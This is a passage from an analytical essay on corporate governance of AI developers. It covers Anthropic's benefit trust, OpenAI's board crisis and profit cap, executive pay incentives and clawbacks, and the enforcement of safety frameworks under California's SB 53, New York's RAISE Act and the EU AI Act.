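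Defenders replied that a body is not powerless just because somebody else can overrule it. Congress can override a US president's veto and remove the president from office, but the presidency is still powerful because those votes are hard to assemble. The certificate later gave this reply some support. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* tried to work out who held which shares and tentatively judged the thresholds very reasonable, though public records did not allow a firm answer.

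The same author also worried that a clause letting the company and certain long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust might allow them to take it over. An independent source told the author that such clauses are normal in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, and matter only if the trustees break the trust's own rules, but the author had not verified this. Publishing the trust agreement would settle the question with little downside for Anthropic.

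The trust cannot dismiss managers directly. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023) reports an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had appointed three of the five directors. It has to work through those directors, who have duties to the company and its stockholders as well as to its mission. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but the trustees may have to replace directors before they can change anything, and they may not have time to do that if a launch is days away.

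The trust has also been slow to use its powers. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. By then, two of the five trustees had left. An update to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with his work at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to work for the US government.

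One reply was that the trust had gained a right to appoint a director, with no deadline, and that a few months is a reasonable time to find a good one. Nothing suggests that managers pushed either trustee out or delayed the appointment. But managers who wanted a weak trust would have had no reason to object to the departures or the wait.

A vacancy can leave an oversight body without a working majority even when the rules promise it one. Anthropic promises that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that the board had seven seats, one of them vacant, so a majority was four seats. If the vacant seat was one of the trust's four, the trust had three of the six sitting directors, and they could not outvote the other three.

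A designer could prohibit loosening any safety threshold while one of the trust's board seats is vacant. Managers would then want the trust to fill the seat quickly. But the trustees could block all loosening by never appointing anyone, so the rule should lapse if they fail to act within, say, 90 days of receiving a list of qualified candidates.

Even with every seat filled, the trust might not focus on safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a trust might prevent fraud or a reckless acquisition but still accept the managers' view of a technical threshold.

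### What central banks show about formal independence

Governments have tried to protect central banks in much the same way. Politicians often want low interest rates before an election, so many countries have laws that give the bank's governor a fixed term and limit the government's power to interfere. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared such laws with practice by scoring the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries and counting how often the governors changed.

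Measuring a central bank's independence by its legal protections often gave a different result from measuring it by how often its governor was replaced. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors customarily resigned when the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 Argentina replaced its governor about 0.93 times a year, so the average governor lasted about 13 months. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation.

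Cukierman and his co-authors warned that low turnover does not prove independence either, because a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades. Cukierman and Webb's *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (1995) therefore examined how often governors lost their posts within six months of a political transition, and found that this was much more likely in developing countries than in industrial ones. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan, used data on 137 countries and found that high inflation itself made a governor's dismissal more likely. Some of the link between turnover and inflation may therefore come from governments replacing governors who had failed.

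Outsiders could apply the same measures to an AI company's oversight body by comparing how long members stay with the length of their terms, and checking whether departures follow disagreements with managers. Anthropic's body has only five trustees, so one resignation changes the figures a lot, and Matheny and Christiano both had ordinary reasons to leave. Anthropic could make the evidence more useful by promising to publish any objection that a departing trustee wants to make public.

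### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more formal power over its chief executive than Anthropic's trust has ever had. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase stockholders' profits. On November 17, 2023, they exercised their legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Their opponents defeated them without needing to amend the company's charter.

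After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many owned equity in OpenAI, then valued at more than $80 billion, and their equity might have become almost worthless if the staff had left. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI reinstated him five days after his dismissal, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

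The directors could dismiss Altman, but managers and investors controlled access to the staff, computing power and money the company needed to keep running. The board also gave the public only a vague reason for its decision, which made it hard for undecided employees to take its side. Prediction markets put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50% for parts of those five days, so a better-prepared board might have prevailed.

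To prepare, the board would have needed a successor whom the staff would accept, evidence it could publish, and some idea of how Microsoft would react. Less drastic powers would also have helped. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive or do nothing will usually do nothing. If it can delay one release, order an outside review or refuse one amendment, it can resist the managers without putting the whole company at risk.

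Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could, although the structure was meant to be more stable. Anthropic's trust is less likely to start such a fight partly because it has no direct power over the chief executive, a limit that reassures investors but should worry anyone designing an oversight body.

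Anthropic's employees would probably matter as much in a crisis as OpenAI's did. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat the board, but Anthropic's might only have to vote, because they have a formal part in overruling the trust if Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus is correct.

### Ben & Jerry's and the guardian that owners cannot remove

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The agreement set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Its members mostly chose their own successors, so Unilever could not pack it with allies. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

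This division of power held for about two decades before the two sides clashed in public. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the brand's business in Israel to the local licensee, which kept selling the ice cream there. The independent board sued, a judge declined to block the deal, and the parties settled. Unilever left the board and its powers in place but sold the part of the business that the decision covered.

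After the settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in 2024, accusing it of silencing the brand's statements on Gaza. Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, and the new owner limited service on the independent board to nine years. That made the board's long-serving chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible. Term limits are common and defensible, but the owner wrote this one during the dispute, and it removed the owner's leading opponent.

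An AI company could avoid oversight by selling or licensing a model to an affiliate that the oversight body does not control. It could also weaken the body by setting new qualifications for trustees that happen to exclude a critic. Safety rules that apply to the model no matter who owns or licenses it can guard against the first. New qualifications should apply only to trustees who join later, so that nobody can use them to remove a sitting member.

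The owner may have a fair complaint, however. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in a 2026 paper that an entrenched guardian, a body given power over a company to protect its mission, can harm the company and be very hard to remove. Guardians without shares avoid one conflict of interest, but they also lose nothing when they make an expensive mistake. They may interpret the mission in ways its founders never intended, or choose successors who share their blind spots. If nobody can dismiss them, the company's only remedy may be a lawsuit.

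Fortune (2026) reports that the paper prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, though both companies put a mission body in control of a public benefit corporation. The paper prefers it because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. Critics called this a sign that the trust is powerless, but on this view it makes the arrangement safe to adopt. Fortune also says OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to relax their 2025 agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult, so even a mission body that investors cannot remove may not last.

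The argument for Anthropic's structure has weakened since Fortune's article appeared on June 1, 2026, the day the company first filed confidentially to go public. The founders' share appeared in a later draft of the filing. If that share counts in a vote on the trust, outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders, who are also managers, would then decide whether investors can use a failsafe that was meant for them.

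Fried's concern and the critics' concern conflict, but a company could respond to both by keeping the power of removal away from managers. It could let outside investors end the trust by a large supermajority, exclude the votes of founders and employees, and delay the result for a year. Managers could then neither abolish the trust nor protect a bad one from removal. Investors would still have a reason to prefer a trust that never stops a launch, so the delay should be long enough that the trust still oversees the release of any model that is nearly ready when they vote.

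## Separating decision-makers' pay from the decisions they make

People who run a company can often set their own pay, and company law has long dealt with this by having someone else approve the amount. But even fully informed shareholders can approve a package that rewards an executive for every early launch. Designers of pay rules therefore have to consider what the pay rewards as well as who approves it.

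### Directors who award themselves shares

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets directors set their own pay. Its courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but not when directors pay themselves. If a shareholder properly challenges that pay, the directors must prove that it was fair to the company, unless shareholders approved it.

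The leading case on what counts as approval is the Delaware Supreme Court's *In Re Investors Bancorp, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2017), about a New Jersey bank holding company. At that stage of the case, the court had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. In June 2015, shareholders approved a plan, with more than 96% of votes in favour, that set aside about 31 million shares for some 1,800 staff, directors and others. The outside directors could receive up to 30% of those shares. Two weeks later, the board awarded its own members $51.7 million. The outside directors received an average of $2.16 million each, up from $133,340 in 2014 and about twelve times what their counterparts at similar companies got.

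The directors argued that shareholders had already approved the plan. The court held that this defense works only if shareholders approved the particular awards, or a formula that leaves the directors no discretion. Approving a pool and a ceiling authorizes directors to make awards but does not approve the awards they choose. The court let the suit go ahead without deciding whether the awards were fair. The same distinction is useful for safety rules, since a body that once agreed that managers may "update thresholds" has not agreed to any particular higher threshold.

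Investors Bancorp already had a pay committee of seven outside directors, advised by a consultant. Neither helped much, because the committee's members were among the people receiving the shares, and a committee is an effective check only on the pay of people outside it.

Delaware made self-interested pay awards easier to defend in March 2025. JD Supra's *SECurities in a SECond Alert* explains that directors and officers are now safe from claims for damages over a self-interested deal if disinterested directors approve it, a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders favors it, or it is fair. When every director receives an award, none is disinterested, so the board still needs the shareholders' approval or proof that the award is fair.

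Lawsuits can recover a lot of money, but slowly. A Detroit pension fund sued Tesla's directors in 2020 over pay they had awarded themselves since 2017. According to Legal Dive, the settlement requires them to return $735 million in cash, shares and options, and to forgo as much as $184 million more. Delaware's highest court did not uphold the settlement until January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Delaware’s Supreme Court Slashes Legal Fees in Tesla Director Pay Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the same ruling cut the fee for the fund's lawyers from $176.1 million to $70.9 million. That reduction gives lawyers less reason to take on the next case.

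Shareholders may also like incentives that should worry someone designing safeguards. In 2018, Tesla's board and most of its disinterested shareholders approved options for Elon Musk that vested in twelve steps as the company met targets for its market value and operations. A lower court cancelled the options, but the Delaware Supreme Court restored them in December 2025 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has promised Musk shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*.

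### What a launch is worth to the person approving it

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, counting some options and unvested awards, according to Financial Express. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of waiting for better safeguards, would raise the share price by 5%. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the closing price on November 23 as $87.64. The table uses that price to show how much different people would gain, assuming nobody has sold any shares.

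| Person | Holding | Gain from a 5% rise |
|---|---|---|
| A founder | about 242 million shares | $1.06 billion |
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | about 16.9 million options and share awards | $74 million |
| An outside director after four years | about $1.3 million in shares | $65,000 |
| A member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | nothing |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would need about 770 years to earn a founder's gain from his salary of $1.38 million.

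Because shares lose value when things go wrong, owning them also makes people cautious about harm to the company, but much less so about harm to everybody else. Suppose the early release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that halves the share price. The founder's expected loss is 0.5% of the stake, or $106 million, a tenth of the gain. The founder cannot lose more than the whole stake, while the public could lose far more.

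The founders' new awards are small compared with what they already own. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each received about 4.6 million restricted stock units (promises of a share once certain conditions are met) between June 2025 and July 2026. Each sibling's units were worth about $384 million at the offering price of $83, but made up less than 2% of their holding. Anthropic's compensation committee, made up entirely of independent directors, could redesign every new award and barely change a founder's interest in the share price. It has more influence over an executive like Rao, who joined later and holds mostly awards granted since 2024.

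NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Anthropic aims to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The only performance condition reported for the 2026 awards is that the registration for the stock market listing takes effect. The awards therefore gave the executives a reason to complete the listing but no comparable reason to finish a safeguard.

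### Overseers who own no shares

The simplest remedy is to have someone with nothing to gain approve the decision. Anthropic states that its trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. Under the listing documents, the trust's special shares no longer carry even a small financial claim. This removes the largest temptation, but managers who can raise the trustees' fees could still reward agreeable trustees, so the company should fix the fees in advance.

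The board is not as independent as the trust. Outside directors will receive $100,000 a year, committee fees and $325,000 a year in share awards, and Financial Express mentions no exception for those the trust elects. A fixed annual sum at least avoids the discretion that Investors Bancorp's directors had over their own awards. But these directors, unlike the trustees, vote on changes to the safety policy. Paying four of them in cash instead of shares would cost Anthropic $1.3 million a year, very little for a company valued at about $1.5 trillion.

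No public evidence shows that the trustees' lack of shares has ever changed a safety decision, but their advice on amendments is not public.

### Making executives wait for their money

A company can also delay its executives' pay. With a *deferred bonus*, the company sets the amount now, pays it years later and can cancel it if something goes wrong in between. The delay allows time for problems to emerge before the company pays, whereas the waiting period for executives' trading plans lets inside information go stale. *Vesting* is the process by which an award comes to belong to its holder over time. The restricted stock units that the Amodeis received in 2025 vest in twelve equal quarterly installments, over about three years.

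Most of the evidence comes from banks, because many regulators blamed bonuses for some of the risks that led to the financial crisis of 2008. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the banks' collapse in 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion. These executives lost a great deal on the shares they still held, but they had already made fortunes.

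Yet making executives hold more shares might not have saved the banks. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, 2011) compared chief executives' holdings at nearly a hundred large US banks before the crisis with how the banks then performed. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to shareholders' did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Chief executives generally had not sold their shares before the crisis, which suggests that they did not see it coming. Long vesting offers little protection against a danger that the holder underestimates or that shareholders are willing to accept.

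Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper tested delayed pay directly in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015). They had 209 loan officers from Indian banks make more than 14,000 assessments of real past loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers who earned more for good loans and lost money on bad ones examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Paying them three months later weakened this effect. Because the researchers already knew how the loans had turned out, the experiment could not measure the benefit of delaying pay until bad loans come to light.

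Britain has required its larger banks to defer part of their senior staff's bonuses since the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), by Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna, found that British banks became less risky relative to other firms after the rules took effect, and that more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Regulators changed many other bank rules in the same years, so the pay rules may not fully explain these results. In October 2025, British regulators cut the longest deferral period for senior bankers from eight years to four, partly to keep London competitive.

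Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp showed in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) that compulsory deferral of pay can even make a company less careful. In their model, a bank pays a manager to put effort into controlling risk. The longer the bank waits to pay, the more it learns about how well the manager controlled risk, but the manager would rather have the money sooner. A regulator can set a minimum delay, but the bank still chooses how much to pay and how much effort to ask for.

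Suppose a manager would accept a delayed bonus if it grew by 10% for each year of delay. A bonus of 100 today would then be worth the same to the manager as 161 in five years or 259 in ten. If a bank must defer bonuses for ten years, rewarding careful risk control becomes expensive, so the bank may offer a weaker incentive for it and managers may take less care. Hoffmann and his co-authors found that very long compulsory delays always backfire in this way.

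Moderate delays in pay reliably help only if the manager has good offers elsewhere. The bank must then raise the deferred sum to keep the manager, who therefore has more to lose if the bank fails. Senior AI researchers certainly have such offers, which is encouraging for an industry-wide rule. But if only one company defers pay, they can leave for a rival that pays immediately.

### Taking pay back, and paying for safety

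Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover excess bonuses from executives after correcting their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The requirement covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, but not shares that vest simply with time. Anthropic's policy, as Financial Express describes it, lets the company recover pay after it corrects its accounts. Under such a rule, an executive who concealed a dangerous test result could keep all their pay if the accounts were correct.

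A recovery rule for safety would need its own trigger, such as a finding by an independent reviewer that an executive knowingly released a model that exceeded a safety threshold or withheld test results. The rule should be lenient toward people who promptly report their own mistakes. The company could keep part of each award in a separate account until the recovery period ends, since money is hard to recover once someone has spent it.

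Recovery rules can also shift misconduct instead of stopping it. In a 2015 study, Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found that, to improve their reported earnings, companies that adopted these rules used fewer accounting tricks but made more cuts to actual spending, such as research.

Pay for meeting safety targets depends on what the company measures. After an explosion killed eleven people on its Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, Transocean told shareholders that the year had been its best for safety by its own statistical measures, and executives received part of their safety bonus. An AI developer that rewarded managers for a low number of incidents, or for keeping models below a threshold, would likewise be paying them to look less hard for problems. It is safer to reward them for finishing a safeguard on time, or for problems that their teams find and fix.

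The size of the reward matters too. After a US government review criticized its security in 2024, Microsoft made part of its senior executives' pay depend on security. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay, mostly in shares, rose by 63% to $79.1 million. No AI developer is publicly known to have delayed a launch or kept a strict threshold because of vesting, deferral, a recovery rule or a safety bonus.

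### OpenAI's cap on profits

In March 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company that could raise money from investors but capped the returns of both investors and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for later ones. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

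The cap on investors' returns was too high to do much to discourage an early launch. Investors gained from every extra dollar of profit until they had made 100 times their investment.

OpenAI then loosened the cap. The Economist reported that under the new terms it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a limit of 100 times into more than 600 times within ten years. In October 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let them ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. Keeping the cap could then have cost the company money it needed.

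OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. Investors and staff exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation also got the right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold after 15 years.

The nonprofit's board had to agree to the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop it, but negotiated conditions instead. The nonprofit was also entitled to the money above the caps. To illustrate what it exchanged, suppose investors and staff were entitled to the first $1 trillion of all profits and the nonprofit to the rest, ignoring the nonprofit's right to extra shares.

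| Total profits | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than under the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful. Investors and staff gain from the change if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the outcome it designed the cap for. Altman received no shares in the restructuring. There is no public evidence that the cap changed a release or a safety threshold while it lasted.

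### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. The listing documents instead refer to 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic, worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes reports that Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, but they have no deadline for giving anything away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

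If a founder were certain to give away 80%, the personal gain in the launch example would fall from $1.06 billion to $212 million, which is still about 150 years of the chief executive's salary. The other $848 million would go to charities, so a founder who cares about their work would still want a high share price. Anthropic's separate Public Benefit Fund gives managers a similar motive, because the board may add another 2% of the company to it each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

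A binding gift would weaken the motive more if the founders gave the shares now to charities they did not control, and those charities sold them promptly. The founders could do this without losing control of the company. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder can keep a say over the special voting share with only 2% of the shares held at the listing.

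### Using pay to silence critics

Pay can also weaken oversight by making people afraid to speak. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and no longer trusted it to act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

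Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales it arranged, which were almost their only way to cash out. Within days of the first report, OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity and released most former staff from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

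The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because an employee deciding whether to speak had to consider losing all their vested equity. In the earlier model, q, the chance of a penalty, falls when former staff stay silent. A company can prevent this by stating in its share plan that vested equity never depends on what the holder says, and that former staff may sell their shares on the same terms as current staff.

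The same danger applies to recovery rules. If managers can take back shares for "misconduct" and also decide what counts as misconduct, they can use the rule against an employee who reports them. People whom those managers neither pay nor appoint should therefore make that decision.

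## Giving outsiders the power to enforce the promise

A board that adopts a safety policy can also forgive a breach of it. The managers then lose nothing, so F, the penalty in the earlier model, is zero however likely somebody is to notice the breach. Rost tests accountability by three conditions: outsiders can observe what an organization does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. A published policy with a good changelog helps with the first condition but not the third. US regulation of AI medical devices meets all three, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later withdraw its permission.

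### How companies kept promises that nobody could enforce

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

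A zero may mean that a company protects its weights well without disclosing how, since no company publishes full details of its security. But the White House couldn't distinguish such a company from a careless one, and it had no penalty for either.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were easier to check. Twenty companies eventually promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. By the end of 2025, eight of them still had not published one, even though the promise left the framework's contents largely to each company. Those eight suffered some bad publicity at most.

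Neither record shows what the same companies would have done under threat of a fine. The twelve companies that published did so without that threat, and they include most of the leading developers. Voluntary promises seem to work best on companies that already want a reputation for safety, but other companies need enforcement more.

### Who can hold a company to its word

A company could give five kinds of outsider the power to enforce its promise. They differ in what lets them act and in what they can take from the company.

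| Holder | What triggers action | Who can act | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | breach of a legal duty | the agency the law names | fines, and sometimes the right to offer a model |
| Attorney general (a US state's chief legal officer) | breach of a safety law, deception, public danger or misuse of a charity's assets | the attorney general | fines, profits, or freedom to carry on as before |
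| Contract partner | breach of an agreed term | the parties, and any outsider whom the contract entitles to sue | compensation, or the partner's business |
| Investors | a false statement that mattered to the share price | people who bought shares and lost money | damages |
| The public | news of a breach | usually only people whom the breach harmed | customers, staff and reputation |

A contract seems to be the simplest way to let outsiders enforce a promise, because a company can sign one without waiting for a legislature. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed by contract that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. Such a declaration would affect both companies' commercial rights, and Microsoft did not want OpenAI to be the only judge. No developer is publicly known to have given a customer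 or supplier the same protection for a safety threshold.

Contracts have two weaknesses as safety devices. First, the parties can agree to change the terms, much as Schelling's house seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. Second, US courts generally award compensation for a loss and refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the loss. If a developer promised a charity that it would pause and then did not, the charity might have no loss that a court could measure. A partner that can withhold something valuable, such as computing power or a large order, relies less on the courts.

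Members of the public rarely have *standing*, the right to bring a case, unless the company harmed them personally, so enforcement falls mostly to governments.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. The law's main duties apply to a *large frontier developer*, a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

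Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify what the company's thresholds should be. A company can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and the same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements about risk. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

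If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes the change visible but does not delay or forbid it, and nobody has to find the justification convincing. A developer could raise a threshold on March 1, release a model under the new threshold the same day, and publish its reasons on March 31.

The fine is also tiny compared with the possible gain. In the earlier example, one Anthropic founder gained $1.06 billion from a 5% rise in the share price. A $1 million fine is less than a thousandth of that, and the company would pay it, not the founder. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law also doesn't require independent audits, which an earlier draft would have required from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

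SB 53 does more to raise q, the chance of a penalty. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Since outsiders seldom see test results, these protections may matter more than the fine. The protections don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

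A company can also use SB 53 to strengthen its own amendment rule. The law requires the company to explain in its framework how it revisits and updates the framework, and to comply with what it writes. A developer whose framework required 90 days' notice for changes, including changes to the notice rule itself, would presumably break the law if it loosened a threshold overnight. Although the fine would still be small, the attorney general could pursue the violation.

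### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

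The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's law closely, including the 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework. It differs mainly in who oversees developers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will receive incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can also write detailed rules, which no California agency can do to the same extent. The attorney general brings lawsuits under the act, which gives private citizens no right to sue.

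The European Union uses a different combination, a binding law and a voluntary code. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the *Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Companies that don't sign it must show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

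Companies that follow the code define risk tiers by measurable model capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They still decide what risk is acceptable, but they have to decide in advance and explain their decision to a regulator that can reply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
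|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | duties from August 2, 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| Changed framework | publish with reasons within 30 days | publish with reasons within 30 days | signatories send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Enforcer | attorney general | attorney general, with a new state office | European Commission |
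| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | none in the act | none in the act | the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

A company with $50 billion in revenue would face a maximum European fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the Californian fine for one violation. Companies that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. None of the three systems requires a company to wait between announcing a looser framework and using it.

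The American laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets, but Zhang and colleagues note that an executive order generally cannot override a state law without an act of Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, but none had passed by early December 2026.

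### Alleged breaches

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyberattack ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level.

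OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had meant by a sentence it wrote. SB 53 lets a court settle such questions only if the attorney general brings a case, and no public case followed.

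If the framework had required OpenAI to follow the stricter reading until an outsider approved the looser one, OpenAI would not have benefited from the ambiguity. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract in favor of the party that didn't draft it, but a company's own safety policy has no such party.

A much larger case arose from the cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a *public nuisance* (a danger to the community at large) and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both claims rest on old, general laws, and press accounts of the suit mention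 no claim under SB 53.

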